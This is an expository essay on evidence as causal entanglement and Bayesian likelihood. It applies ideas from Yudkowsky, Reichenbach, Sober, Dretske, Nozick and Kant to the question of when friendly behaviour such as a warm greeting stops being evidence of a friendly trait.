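# Evidence as causal entanglement, and when behaviour stops revealing a person's traits

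## What makes one event evidence of another

People cannot observe friendliness, honesty or loyalty directly, so they infer these lasting traits from conduct such as a greeting, a kept promise or a favour at an awkward moment. According to one account, such inferences work like any other use of evidence. An event is evidence of a hidden fact when causes and effects link the two, so that the event would have been different had the fact been different. The same conduct can therefore be good evidence of a trait in one person and poor evidence in another, depending on what produced it.

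Suppose Anna and Ben both greet a newcomer warmly at a party, with the same smile, handshake and words. Anna does it because she is friendly, and Ben because he wants the newcomer to like him. Someone who takes Anna's greeting as a sign of friendliness is tracing it to its real cause. Ben may be friendly too, but he could have given the same greeting if he weren't. A wish like his can weaken a warm greeting as evidence of anyone's friendliness. To say how much, we first need to know what connects the greeting to friendliness.

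### The shoelace and the lottery machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, set out the causal account of evidence in his September 2007 essay *What Is Evidence?*. His example is a walker whose shoelaces come untied and who soon comes to believe that they are untied. Some of the sunlight that bounces off the laces enters the walker's pupils and hits the retina, where it triggers nerve impulses. The impulses travel to the visual areas of the brain, which build a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the walker recognises an untied lace. Each step is a physical event that causes the next. The resulting belief matches the state of the laces, and if they had been tied, the same process would have led to a different belief.

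Evidence, on Yudkowsky's definition, is "an event entangled, by links of cause and effect," with whatever one wants to know about. He means nothing quantum by the word. Two things are entangled in his sense when they end up in correlated states because of the causal links between them. (Whether every useful correlation has to come from such links is a further question.)

On this account, an event is entangled with something only if it happens differently for different states of that thing, so causal influence alone is not enough. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that beeps when someone enters lottery numbers, whether they are winning or losing. Entering numbers causes the beep, but a person who hears it learns only that somebody has entered numbers, not whether those numbers will win. Light from shoelaces would be just as useless for telling whether they were tied if it arrived in the same state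 either way. Similarly, a man who tells everyone he meets how lovely it is to see them, including the people he avoids, has given no evidence of being pleased.

In the comments on *What is Evidence?*, preserved on GreaterWrong, one reader asked why Yudkowsky did not simply define evidence as whatever changes the probability of a claim. Another replied that a definition in terms of probability explains what evidence is, while the causal definition explains how a camera or a person comes to have it. Both definitions are useful for judging someone's character.

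A third commenter imagined two cards from a shuffled pack lying face down, and an all-knowing being who has promised to put a monument on the moon if and only if their colours match. The right-hand card affects whether the monument appears. But someone who turns over only that card and finds it red learns nothing about the monument, because the chance of a match is still 25 in 51. The right-hand card is evidence about the monument only to someone who also knows the left-hand card's colour. Yudkowsky's technical wording allows for this, since it makes evidence relative to what the observer is uncertain about. Similarly, what an observer can learn from someone's conduct, such as a greeting, depends on what the observer already knows about that person's situation.

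### How evidence passes from one thing to another

Entanglement can spread. If light from the shoelaces falls on a rock, the rock ends up much the same whether the laces were tied or untied, so, as Yudkowsky points out, it isn't useful evidence about them. If the same light falls on photographic film, the film changes in a way that depends on the laces, so the photograph is evidence about them. A working brain also changes in a way that depends on the laces, so the walker's belief about them is evidence too. If the walker truthfully tells a friend over the phone that the laces are untied, the friend also has evidence, without having seen the shoes.

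The belief must depend on the laces, the words on the belief, and the friend's new belief on the words. If any one link responds the same way to every state, it breaks the chain, however reliable the others are. A person whose retina settled into one state regardless of the light would be blind, and Yudkowsky likewise criticizes beliefs that people hold no matter what they see. For a related reason, he is suspicious of anyone who claims to believe something on private grounds that could never persuade another person. If the belief depended on the facts, honest people who trusted one another's honesty ought to be able to pass it on.

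Speech is the link most likely to fail, because a speaker can have reasons for saying something that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. There are imperfect signs of which box it is in; for example, blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. An arguer offers to speak for whichever owner bids more. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes and weighs them, and only then writes that box B probably contains the diamond.

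The two conclusions read almost alike, but the inquirer would have written something else if the signs on the boxes had been different. The arguer would have written something else only if the other owner had paid more, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence of which owner paid more. Yudkowsky allows that owners with a strong case may be readier to bid, which would give the arguer's conclusion a slight connection with the diamond. A bad motive also doesn't make a statement false. If the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

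Anna and Ben differ in much the same way as the inquirer and the arguer. We can find out what a warm greeting is evidence of by asking what would have had to be different for it not to happen.

### Putting numbers on a greeting

So far this section has treated evidence as all or nothing, but evidence about people hardly ever is, because friendly people are sometimes curt and unfriendly people are often pleasant. Probability theory describes partial evidence with four quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out three of them in detail.

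The prior is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It often starts from a base rate, which is how common the thing is in the relevant group. The posterior is the probability after seeing the evidence. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, also known as the Bayes factor: how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule that connects them is short when one writes probabilities as odds:

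posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all people are friendly, and that friendly people greet a newcomer warmly 90% of the time, while everyone else does so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a warm greeting is 90 divided by 30, or 3. A warm greeting therefore raises the odds that the greeter is friendly from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the probability from 50% to 75%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 200 people, 90 of the 100 friendly ones and 30 of the other 100 greet warmly, so 90 of the 120 warm greetings, or 75%, come from friendly people.

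A cool greeting changes the estimate more than a warm one does, because unfriendly people greet warmly more often than friendly people greet coolly. Friendly people fail to greet warmly 10% of the time and others 70% of the time, so a cool greeting is seven times as probable from someone who is not friendly, and it lowers the probability of friendliness from 50% to 12.5%.

The prior matters as much as the ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the same 90% and 30% for a medical test in a population where one patient in five is sick. A patient who tests positive has only a 43% chance of being sick. Likewise, if one party guest in five is friendly, a warm greeting is still more likely to come from somebody who isn't. The absolute percentages don't matter as long as their ratio stays the same. A greeting that 60% of friendly people and 20% of others give would be exactly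 as informative as one that 90% and 30% give, because the ratio is 3 both times. When the two percentages are equal, the ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior, so the greeting, like the lottery machine's beep, is not evidence either way.

Repeated observations can quickly add up to strong evidence. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, the sequel to his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky describes a box that always beeps for the winning lottery combination and beeps a quarter of the time for a losing one. One beep has a likelihood ratio of 4, and beeps from two such boxes have a combined ratio of 16. Likewise, two warm greetings with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability of friendliness from 50% to 90%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the person is friendly, the first greeting doesn't help predict the second. People's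 behaviour often doesn't meet this condition, because people have habits and standing motives. If Ben greets the newcomer warmly on Monday because he wants to be liked, he will probably do it on Tuesday for the same reason, so the second greeting adds little evidence.

Even strong evidence can be too weak to establish something rare. In Yudkowsky's lottery, which has about 131 million possible combinations, ten boxes beeping together have a likelihood ratio of roughly a million to one, yet more than a hundred losing combinations would still pass the test for every winner. Someone looking for unusual loyalty or courage faces a milder version of the same problem.

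Likelihoods depend on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulas make each one conditional on the hypothesis, on background assumptions and on how the observation came about. The 90% and the 30% might hold for parties but be badly wrong for funerals or job interviews. An observer who applies them to a different kind of occasion is assuming that they still hold. That assumption may be false, and the observer can't detect the mistake from the arithmetic.

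A likelihood ratio describes one observation, whereas the fourth quantity, mutual information, is an average over everything the observer might have seen. Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, describe it as the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from knowing another. It is usually measured in bits. An observer who considers two possibilities equally likely, as in the greeting example, starts with one bit of uncertainty. After a warm greeting 0.81 bits remain, and after a cool one 0.54. Warm greetings make up 60% of the total, so the average remainder is about 0.70 bits. The mutual information between greeting and friendliness is therefore about 0.30 bits, which means that one greeting removes on average a little under a third of the uncertainty. Mutual information is zero only when the two things are statistically independent. Yudkowsky's technical restatement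 of his definition requires some mutual information between the event and its target.

The same quantity makes the point about chains exact. Latham and Roudi give a theorem, the data processing inequality, which states that a later link can never hold more information about the source than the link before it. Suppose the observer missed the party and relies on a friend who describes greetings correctly nine times in ten. The friend will report a warm greeting for 82% of friendly people and 34% of the others. The ratio falls from 3 to about 2.4, and the probability of friendliness after such a report is 71%, compared with 75% after seeing the greeting. If the friend calls every greeting warm, the ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence of friendliness. The theorem applies only if the greeting is the friend's sole source of information about the greeter. A friend who has known the greeter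 for years may well know more than the greeting could show.

### Traits, signals and cues

The hidden fact in all these examples is a trait. LOUIS's *Personality and Behavior*, an open psychology textbook chapter, describes traits as relatively enduring characteristics that influence behaviour across many situations, and lists friendliness among them. *An English list of trait words* uses a definition from Roberts and colleagues, which identifies traits with "relatively enduring patterns of thoughts, feelings, and behaviors" that reflect a tendency to respond in certain ways. If friendliness were only a pattern of friendly acts, a warm greeting would be part of it. On the causal account, the greeting is an effect and the trait is one of its possible causes, so the textbook's definition is the one that fits. "Disposition" means the same thing as "trait". Under both definitions, a trait lasts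 and appears in more than one setting, whereas a good mood at a party may do neither.

Researchers who study animal and human communication distinguish signals from cues. A signal is a behaviour or feature that someone produces because of its effect on an observer's beliefs. A cue also informs an observer, but nobody produced it for that purpose. In *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) gives the example of an injured deer whose limp shows a wolf that it is easy prey, which does the deer no good. One of his examples of a signal is a T-shirt with a picture of a student's favourite band, which she wears in the hope of meeting people who share her taste. Biologists usually define signals by their evolutionary history, but Smaldino notes that the definition could extend to signals that people learn or choose deliberately. Most of the signals that matter in judging character are of this kind.

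A signal can be honest. In Smaldino's plainest example, someone points to the toaster because a friend's lost keys are beside it. In *Animal signals*, Laidre and Johnstone count a mouse's rustling in the undergrowth as a cue rather than a signal, because it is a by-product of looking for food, but they add that many signals probably began as cues. Threat displays, for example, often look like shortened versions of a species' real attack, so movements that once merely preceded a fight may have become a way of announcing one.

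One act can be both a signal and a cue. Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, observes that every job applicant's résumé is a signal of ability, and that a poor one is also unintended evidence that the applicant lacks it. (She counts signals as a kind of cue; this report uses "cue" in the narrower sense.) Anna's greeting is a cue to her friendliness if she gave no thought to how it would look. If she smiled partly to let the newcomer know she was welcome, it is also an honest signal. Ben means his greeting as a signal of friendliness, but to anyone who notices how closely he watches for the newcomer's reaction, it is also a cue that he wants to be liked.

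## Checking where a correlation comes from

The reader who asked Yudkowsky why he had not simply defined evidence by probability had a good case. On that definition, an event E is evidence for a hypothesis H whenever learning E raises the probability of H, even if nobody knows what connects the two. Sailors took a red evening sky as a sign of fair weather long before anyone could explain it, and it was evidence if fair weather followed red skies more often than grey ones.

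The probabilistic definition also works in both directions, so people can reason from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect, even though causation runs only one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* gives the rule that E multiplies the probability of H by the same factor as H multiplies the probability of E. In the party example, a warm greeting raises the probability that the greeter is friendly from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5. Learning that Anna is friendly raises the probability that she will greet the next guest warmly from 60% to 90%, which is the same factor.

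The case for the causal definition begins with where the probabilities come from. Someone who is sure that black cats bring bad luck will think bad luck more likely after one crosses the road. If any sincerely held probabilities will do, the cat is evidence of bad luck for that person. A defender of the probabilistic definition can insist on probabilities that match how often things happen together. But the explanation of why clouds and rain go together, while black cats and misfortunes do not, will be about causes.

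Yudkowsky uses both definitions. In the text on Read the Sequences, a website that hosts his essays, the technical version of his causal definition requires only mutual information, which depends on probabilities and not on causes. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* he treats evidence and mutual information as two ways of looking at the same thing.

He connects the two definitions with an argument from physics in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. If a mind could gain information about something without interacting with it, someone could build a machine that broke the second law of thermodynamics, so people have to observe a thing to form accurate beliefs about it. The argument covers how information gets into a mind, but people often observe one thing to learn about another. The two definitions pick out the same evidence only if causes also explain every correlation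 between what people observe and what they want to know.

### How two things come to be correlated

In the most familiar case, the target causes the evidence. Rain wets the pavement, so a wet pavement in the morning is evidence that it rained overnight. Anna's greeting is evidence of her friendliness in the same way.

The evidence can also cause the target. In *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, Kinney gives the example of someone who sees a cloudy sky and becomes more confident that it will rain. Similarly, someone who knows that a colleague was up all night with a sick child can predict that the colleague will probably be short-tempered at the morning meeting. In these cases, asking whether the evidence would have been different had the target been different makes sense only if one reasons backwards from effect to cause. For example, if rain had not been on the way, the sky would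 probably have been clearer.

Sometimes neither thing causes the other. When the mercury in a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but the barometer doesn't affect the weather. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, turned this pattern into a general principle in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it as follows. Suppose that A and B happen together more often than chance would produce:

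p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

Then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is a common cause, it makes both A and B more probable, and it also "screens off" one from the other. This means that once we know whether C happened, learning A no longer changes the probability of B:

p(A and B, given C) = p(A, given C) × p(B, given C)

The same equation must hold when C did not happen. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped can't predict a storm any better by reading the barometer, and a storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken and the mercury stays up.

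Reichenbach's own example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. When both are ill, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%, so even when we know the common cause of a correlation, we can't be certain that it was present on a particular night.

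Many predictions about people depend on a common cause. If a newcomer expects Anna to help him move house because she greeted him warmly, he assumes that her friendliness causes both the greeting and the help. If friendliness is all that connects the greeting and the help, an old friend who knows exactly how friendly Anna is can ignore the greeting when predicting whether she will help.

A correlation can also come from how someone chose the sample. Suppose 100 people apply to a firm, of whom 25 are both clever and pleasant, 25 are only clever, 25 are only pleasant, and 25 are neither. Cleverness and pleasantness are therefore unrelated among the applicants. The firm rejects the 25 who are neither and hires the rest. Of its 75 employees, 50 (67%) are pleasant, but only half of the clever ones are, compared with all of the others. An employee's cleverness is therefore evidence against his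 being pleasant, although cleverness has not made anybody unpleasant and the two traits have no common cause.

Statisticians know this effect as Berkson's paradox. It arises whenever two things both influence whether a case gets into the sample. Reichenbach struggled with it and, according to Glymour's *As Time Goes By*, wrongly thought it unusual for a shared effect to make independent causes dependent in this way. The firm's hiring is a causal process, so a broad causal account can include this kind of evidence. But the test of changing the target fails completely, because a clever employee would have been no less clever if he had been more pleasant.

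### Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice

The best-known counterexample to Reichenbach's principle comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen over the centuries, so years with expensive bread tend to be years with high water. Sober argues in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001) that any two steadily rising quantities will be correlated, even if they are causally independent.

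San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's figures for eight years. The sea level rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread from 4 to 20. Each is above its average in the same four years. If the two were independent, we would expect both to be above average in a quarter of the years, not half. Knowing that the price of bread was above average in one of these years is enough to be sure that the sea level was too.

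One reply is that the correlation exists in the record but not in any underlying probabilities. A statistician who draws balls from an urn can estimate the proportion of black ones because each draw is independent of the last. But a high sea this year makes a high sea next year very likely, so eight years of sea levels are much less informative than eight draws. San Pedro reports that Kevin Hoover defends the principle in this way, by distinguishing an association in a sample from a correlation in the probabilities that a model of the sample would need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that illnesses also last for more than a day, so a rule that excludes Sober's example might exclude the theatre troupe too.

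Daniel Steel, whose reply San Pedro also discusses, accepts that the correlation is genuine and explains it by mixing. Both figures are low in a batch of early years and high in a batch of late years. They may be independent within each batch, but pooling the batches produces a correlation. Steel concludes that Sober's counterexample stands and that the principle doesn't apply to data with trends.

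San Pedro looks for something that screens off the bread price from the sea level, and finds the date. Once we know that a year belongs to the later half, we can be certain that both figures are above average, so checking one gives us no further information about whether the other is. But he admits that he can't see how a date could be a cause. He also cites a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues which shows that one can always add events to a probability model so that any finite set of correlations has a common cause in the mathematical sense. Some of those events may correspond to nothing in the world. *The common cause principle* describes a similar difficulty. The bread price and sea level at an earlier time might together screen off the later values, but hardly anyone would call that pair of facts a common cause. San Pedro prefers to say that correlations like Sober's come from how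 people model the data and need no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show that it makes no practical difference.

The same argument took place more informally in the comments under an online essay. *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* claimed that every correlation is due either to coincidence or to a fairly short causal chain. A commenter pointed out that the Moon is moving away from the Earth while the Andromeda galaxy approaches the Milky Way, so the two distances have a strong negative correlation but no causal connection. The author then limited the claim to correlations that survive a proper statistical treatment, and conceded that there may be no complete checklist for what counts as proper.

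Whether the price of bread is evidence about the sea level depends on what the observer already knows. If somebody picks one of Sober's eight years at random and says only that bread was expensive, that is excellent evidence about the sea level for a listener who doesn't know the year, but no evidence for one who does. The price of bread doesn't affect the sea level, and the two have no common cause, so it seems that evidence doesn't always require a causal link between the two things. Causes do explain why each figure depends on the date.

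People's behaviour also has trends. Suppose a new colleague's greetings grow warmer over her first six months while her reports improve. A manager who compares the months will find that warmer greetings go with better reports, though both may have improved as she settled in. A curt greeting one morning in the seventh month is no reason to expect a bad report.

### Sums and other truths of logic

Two events can be connected by logic rather than by causation. A dart that hits the inner ring of a target has also hit the target, but hitting the ring didn't cause it to hit the target. Defenders of Reichenbach's principle therefore restrict it to distinct events, although according to the encyclopedia, nobody has found an easy way to say which events are distinct enough.

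Mathematics is a harder case. Two friends separately add 38 and 47 on a restaurant bill, and both get 85. Their agreement is good evidence that the total is right. But the fact that 38 and 47 make 85 doesn't happen at any time or place, and it can't cause anyone to write anything. We also can't ask what the friends would have written if the sum had been different, because it couldn't have been. Even if someone put two stones beside two others and counted five, the sensible conclusion would be that an extra stone had come from somewhere.

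The probabilistic definition has its own problem here, because the standard rules of probability give every truth of logic a probability of 1, and people who apply them to arithmetic usually treat its truths the same way. Nothing can raise a probability that is already 1, so the friends' agreement would not be evidence. To count it as evidence, we have to relax the rules to allow for people who are unsure of their sums.

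A defender of the causal account can ask what would have happened if the bill, rather than the arithmetic, had been different. If the second figure had been 48, careful friends would have written 86. Their schooling and attention make their answers depend on the figures in the same way as the right answer does. This explains how the friends came to be reliable, but it doesn't make arithmetic a cause of their answers. Yudkowsky set logical truths aside as a complication in his essay on thermodynamics. That seems reasonable for an account of evidence about events and people, but the account then doesn't cover all evidence.

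### Dretske on information and Nozick on knowledge

Two American philosophers had worked on similar questions well before Yudkowsky. Fred Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. A greeting that leaves a 25% chance that the greeter is unfriendly may be useful, but it doesn't carry the information that she is friendly. One of Dretske's reasons was that he wanted information to survive any number of accurate copies. A probability below 1 can shrink with each copy, as the probability of friendliness did when the observer had to rely on a friend's report of the greeting.

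For Dretske, a signal can carry information about something even if neither causes the other. If two televisions show the same broadcast, the picture on one carries information about the picture on the other, although neither affects the other. But he holds that a person knows something only if the information causes or sustains the belief. If a guest has excellent evidence that Anna is friendly but believes it because he likes her shoes, he doesn't know that she is friendly.

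Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person knows a fact only if they believe it, would not have believed it if it had been false, and would still have believed it if it had been true in slightly different circumstances. Suppose Ben is friendly but would have given the same greeting if he weren't. The newcomer who judges him by the greeting is right that he is friendly but doesn't know it, because they would have believed the same thing if he were unfriendly.

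Nozick refined this condition using the example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would have believed it anyway. Still, she surely knows he is well when he is standing in front of her. Nozick therefore held fixed the method by which she formed her belief. She would have noticed an illness by looking at him, but not by listening to the family. An observer of character can likewise ask of each source separately whether it would have been different if the person's character were different. The condition doesn't help with mathematical truths, which could not have been false, so for those Nozick relied on the other half of his test.

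The likelihood ratio is better suited to assessing a greeting than either theory because, unlike them, it allows for degrees. But Nozick's question is a good reminder to estimate how probable the same behaviour would have been without the trait, which is the number people most often forget.

### What causes add to a measured correlation

An observer often doesn't need a causal explanation to make good predictions, as long as circumstances stay the same. Someone who has watched a barometer for years in one house can use it to predict storms without having heard of atmospheric pressure. But if he carries it up a mountain, the mercury will fall as he climbs, even if no storm is coming. He couldn't have predicted this from his past readings, but he could have if he had known why the mercury falls.

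Several causal explanations can fit the same measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest case, in which X and Z are correlated but the correlation disappears once Y is held fixed. X may affect Z through Y, Z may affect X through Y, or Y may cause both. All three produce the same pattern of correlations, so more observations of the same kind won't distinguish them. But they can lead to different results when someone intervenes to change X.

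Suppose the most cheerful people in an office also have the most friends there, and the company is about to move one of them, Clara, to a branch where she knows nobody. If her cheerfulness won her the friends, she will probably stay cheerful and make new ones. If the friends made her cheerful, she may be glum there at first. If an easygoing boss put everyone in a good mood and gave them time to talk, what happens will depend on her new boss. Her colleagues could have recorded her moods and friendships for years without learning which outcome to expect, unless something had changed her mood without changing her friendships, or the reverse.

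Correlations that come from selection are the easiest to break. In the firm above, clever employees are less likely to be pleasant than their colleagues, but an employee who applied this rule to clever people at a neighbour's dinner would be wrong, because nobody had turned away guests who were neither clever nor pleasant. Correlations that come from trends can break over time. Bread prices and sea levels will stay correlated only while both keep rising, and a bread subsidy could end the correlation without changing sea levels.

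Causal knowledge can also be mistaken, and even when it is right, it doesn't supply the numbers. Suppose someone measured the 90% and 30% for warm greetings at parties where the guests had nothing to gain from one another, and the newcomer at the next party is looking to hire someone. An observer who knows that people also greet warmly when they want something will expect the 30% to rise, but to say how far, he needs to know how many guests want the job and how easily they can act friendly.

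## How a wish to seem friendly replaces friendliness as the cause

Before counting the guests who want the job, the observer should decide what he wants to know about them. If he only wants to know whether a guest will be good company for the rest of the evening, one who is warm because he wants a job will be as good as one who is warm by nature, since he will want the job all evening. But if the observer wants to know how a guest treats people who can do nothing for him, the reason for the warmth matters a great deal.

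### The honest shopkeeper and the styrofoam dish

Immanuel Kant gave the classic example in his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A busy shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even customers too inexperienced to notice if he overcharged them. Kant says this isn't enough to show that the man acted from honesty, because "his own advantage required it" (extracted in God and the Good Life's *Do Your Duty*, a teaching essay from the University of Notre Dame).

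The philosopher David Velleman explains Kant's point with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract more customers. The other would rather short-change people and refrains only because it is wrong. A regular customer will get the right change from either. A tourist who can't count the local coins and will never come back would be safer with the second shopkeeper.

Kant asked which acts have moral worth, not which acts help an observer predict someone's conduct. He thought that people who help others out of natural sympathy deserve praise but not high esteem, and he would have judged Anna's friendly greeting the same way. He had more esteem for a philanthropist whose grief has extinguished his sympathy but who still helps people out of duty. An observer who took this help as a sign of fellow feeling would be wrong, but would be right to expect more help from the man, even where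 nobody would hear of it, because his help doesn't depend on a reward.

Philosophers who study dispositions call what the prudent shopkeeper does mimicking. On the simplest theory, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in those conditions. A fragile glass, for instance, would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from the philosopher David Lewis. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot. If anyone strikes the dish, he will hear it and tear the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, so it mimics fragility, and the man is the mimicker.

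The encyclopedia describes two related kinds of interference. Packing material around a glass masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking, though the glass is as fragile as ever. A "fink" changes the disposition itself at the moment of the test, like a device that makes a dead wire live whenever something is about to touch it.

Each of these has a counterpart at a party. If Ben isn't friendly, his wish to be liked makes him mimic friendliness. Anna may greet people coolly in the week after her father's funeral because grief masks her friendliness. Some hosts grow fond of each visitor, then lose interest once the visitor has gone. Their friendliness is real during the visit, but it is poor evidence of how they will behave next week.

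Philosophers disagree about the dish. Choi and Gundersen say that it is disposed to break when struck, but only when the man who hates styrofoam is nearby. Lewis says that a fragile thing breaks through a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't involve anyone's hatred of styrofoam. His answer fits the feeling that Ben's warmth comes about in the wrong way, but an observer at a party sees the greeting and not the process behind it. Choi and Gundersen's answer is more useful to the observer, because applying it means stating the conditions under which a disposition holds. Ben is disposed to be warm to people whose good opinion he wants. His greeting to the newcomer doesn't settle whether he would be warm to anyone else.

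### Two objections

The comparison with the dish is imperfect because the man who hates styrofoam is separate from the dish, while Ben's wish to be liked is part of Ben. If he has had this wish since childhood, and it affects how he behaves at work, at home and on holiday, then it is a trait too. Someone could object that his greeting therefore still reveals a trait, and that nothing is wrong with the evidence. The psychologist John Sabini and colleagues similarly argue that situations influence people through what they already want or fear, such as embarrassment, so explaining behaviour by the situation doesn't rule out explaining it by the person.

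The objection is correct, and for some purposes Ben's wish to seem friendly is enough. A hotel can hire him as a receptionist, because he will have guests to please whenever he is on duty. But a family who want someone to sit with a grandfather who can no longer tell anybody how his day went should look for friendliness. The two traits produce the same conduct in front of an audience but may not without one, so an observer who knows only that Ben has one or the other doesn't know how he will behave when the audience leaves.

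A different objection is that people can mean a deliberate smile. In *Fake smiles are real smiles*, McKinley Valentine describes someone who is jealous of a lovely acquaintance, knows the acquaintance doesn't deserve coldness, and forces a smile. The smile took effort, but it communicates the kindness the person intends. Someone who grins from nerves on hearing terrible news smiles spontaneously, but the grin doesn't convey anything they mean.

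The causal account supports Valentine here. Without any kindness, the jealous person would have been cold to the acquaintance, so the forced smile depends on kindness and is evidence of it. But if the acquaintance also chairs a hiring committee, and the jealous person wants the job badly enough to smile for that reason alone, the smile would appear with or without kindness. That smile is also deliberate, but it is not good evidence of kindness.

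People may also put on signs of friendliness because they are friendly and nobody has noticed. Emrik, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, stopped using smileys so that people who didn't use them wouldn't look unfriendly by comparison. Emrik meant to feel kindly and write plainly, but readers so often took the comments as combative that Emrik went back to smileys. A wish to seem friendly is one cause of these smileys, but that wish comes from goodwill.

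A commenter on the same post reported practising *mettā*, a Buddhist exercise in goodwill, for about half a second each time they wrote "I hope you're well" in an email. Repetition like this might produce the feeling that the phrase expresses. If Ben greets people warmly for ten years in order to be liked, he may come to enjoy it and go on doing it when he has nothing to gain. An observer would then be right to infer that he is warm, though the same inference would have been wrong in the first year. The habit might also stay narrower than the trait, so that Ben could greet strangers by reflex and still not help them when they need it.

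### How the replacement happens

Suppose that at first nobody at Ben's firm gains anything by greeting newcomers warmly. Most of the people who do it are friendly, and their colleagues come to see it as a sign of friendliness. They like having friendly people around, so they invite the warm greeters to lunch, confide in them and recommend them for good projects. They mean to reward friendliness, but they can see only the greeting, so they reward anyone who greets newcomers warmly.

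Ben then learns that warm greetings lead to invitations. He may work this out, or he may pick it up without thinking, as a child who gets a smile for saying thank you says it more often. Either way, he begins to want the invitations.

A weak wish to seem friendly may make little difference. If Ben is unfriendly, the prospect of lunch might not get him to cross the room on a bad morning. But if the wish is strong enough and the greeting easy enough, the wish produces the greeting by itself. Ben then greets newcomers warmly even when he is tired or bored, or dislikes them.

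By this stage Ben's greeting no longer varies with his friendliness. It is now entangled with the reward, and is evidence of that instead, because it would have been different if colleagues had not handed out invitations or if he had not cared about them.

All of this can happen without Ben becoming any less friendly. If he is friendly and also wants to be asked to lunch, either cause would have been enough to produce the greeting. So his having a motive to be nice doesn't mean he was nice only for that reason, and the observer can't tell from the greeting whether he was.

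The observer also loses information about people who have no such motive. Anna still greets people warmly because she is friendly. But a newcomer who can't tell her motives from Ben's has to treat their greetings alike, so he is less confident that Anna is friendly than he would be at a firm where warm greetings brought no reward.

### An argument with its conclusion written first

The hired arguer in *The Bottom Line* is in the same position as Ben. Buyers pay more for a box when someone argues well that it contains the diamond, so owners pay for arguments, and the fee alone is enough to produce the conclusion.

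Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine many copies of the auction. In some fixed percentage of the copies where the arguer has written that box B contains the diamond, it is actually in box A. Nothing the arguer then writes above that conclusion changes the percentage. Similarly, somebody like Ben is friendly on some fixed share of the occasions when he has decided to be charming, and the handshakes and jokes that follow don't change that share.

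The essay is mainly a warning about people's own thinking. Yudkowsky describes a driver whose brakes squeal. The driver doesn't want to pay for new ones, so he looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. His conclusion depends on the price of the repair, and he would have reached it whether the brakes were sound or failing. Yudkowsky says the driver's real rule is never to repair anything expensive.

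Replacement is often less complete than in these examples. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing case is hard to make, and usually harder when the claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hired arguer can make a convincing case that a box contains the diamond 90% of the time when it does and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a probability of 50% to 60%.

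This is consistent with Yudkowsky's many auctions. The diamond is in box B in a fixed percentage of all the copies where the arguer wrote "box B", but it is there more often in those where the arguer also found plenty to say for that box. Behaviour that unfriendly people find difficult likewise keeps some of its value as evidence of friendliness, even when everyone has a reason to attempt it. A smile and a handshake are weaker evidence because most people can manage them.

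*Against the Bottom Line* objects that people don't normally stop once they have written their conclusion. They reach it by intuition, look for reasoning that supports it, then check that reasoning and change or discard what fails. Bias enters mostly at the checking stage, because people stop too soon when the argument suits them. In an example from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, someone tentatively writes 65 where an unbiased answer would be 45, and ends up at 55. The final answer is wrong but still depends partly on the facts. Similarly, if a party guest arrives determined to be charming but can't help looking bored after ten minutes, his behaviour may still depend partly on how he feels.

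Yudkowsky also warns readers not to use the essay as an all-purpose reason for dismissing people they disagree with. The same warning applies to judging character, because anyone can say of any kind act that the person must have wanted something. An observer who says this whenever someone he dislikes does something kind has decided his conclusion in advance, and his opinion no longer varies with how that person behaves. To do better, he needs to estimate how common the motive is and what difference it makes.

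### The greeting example with a motive added

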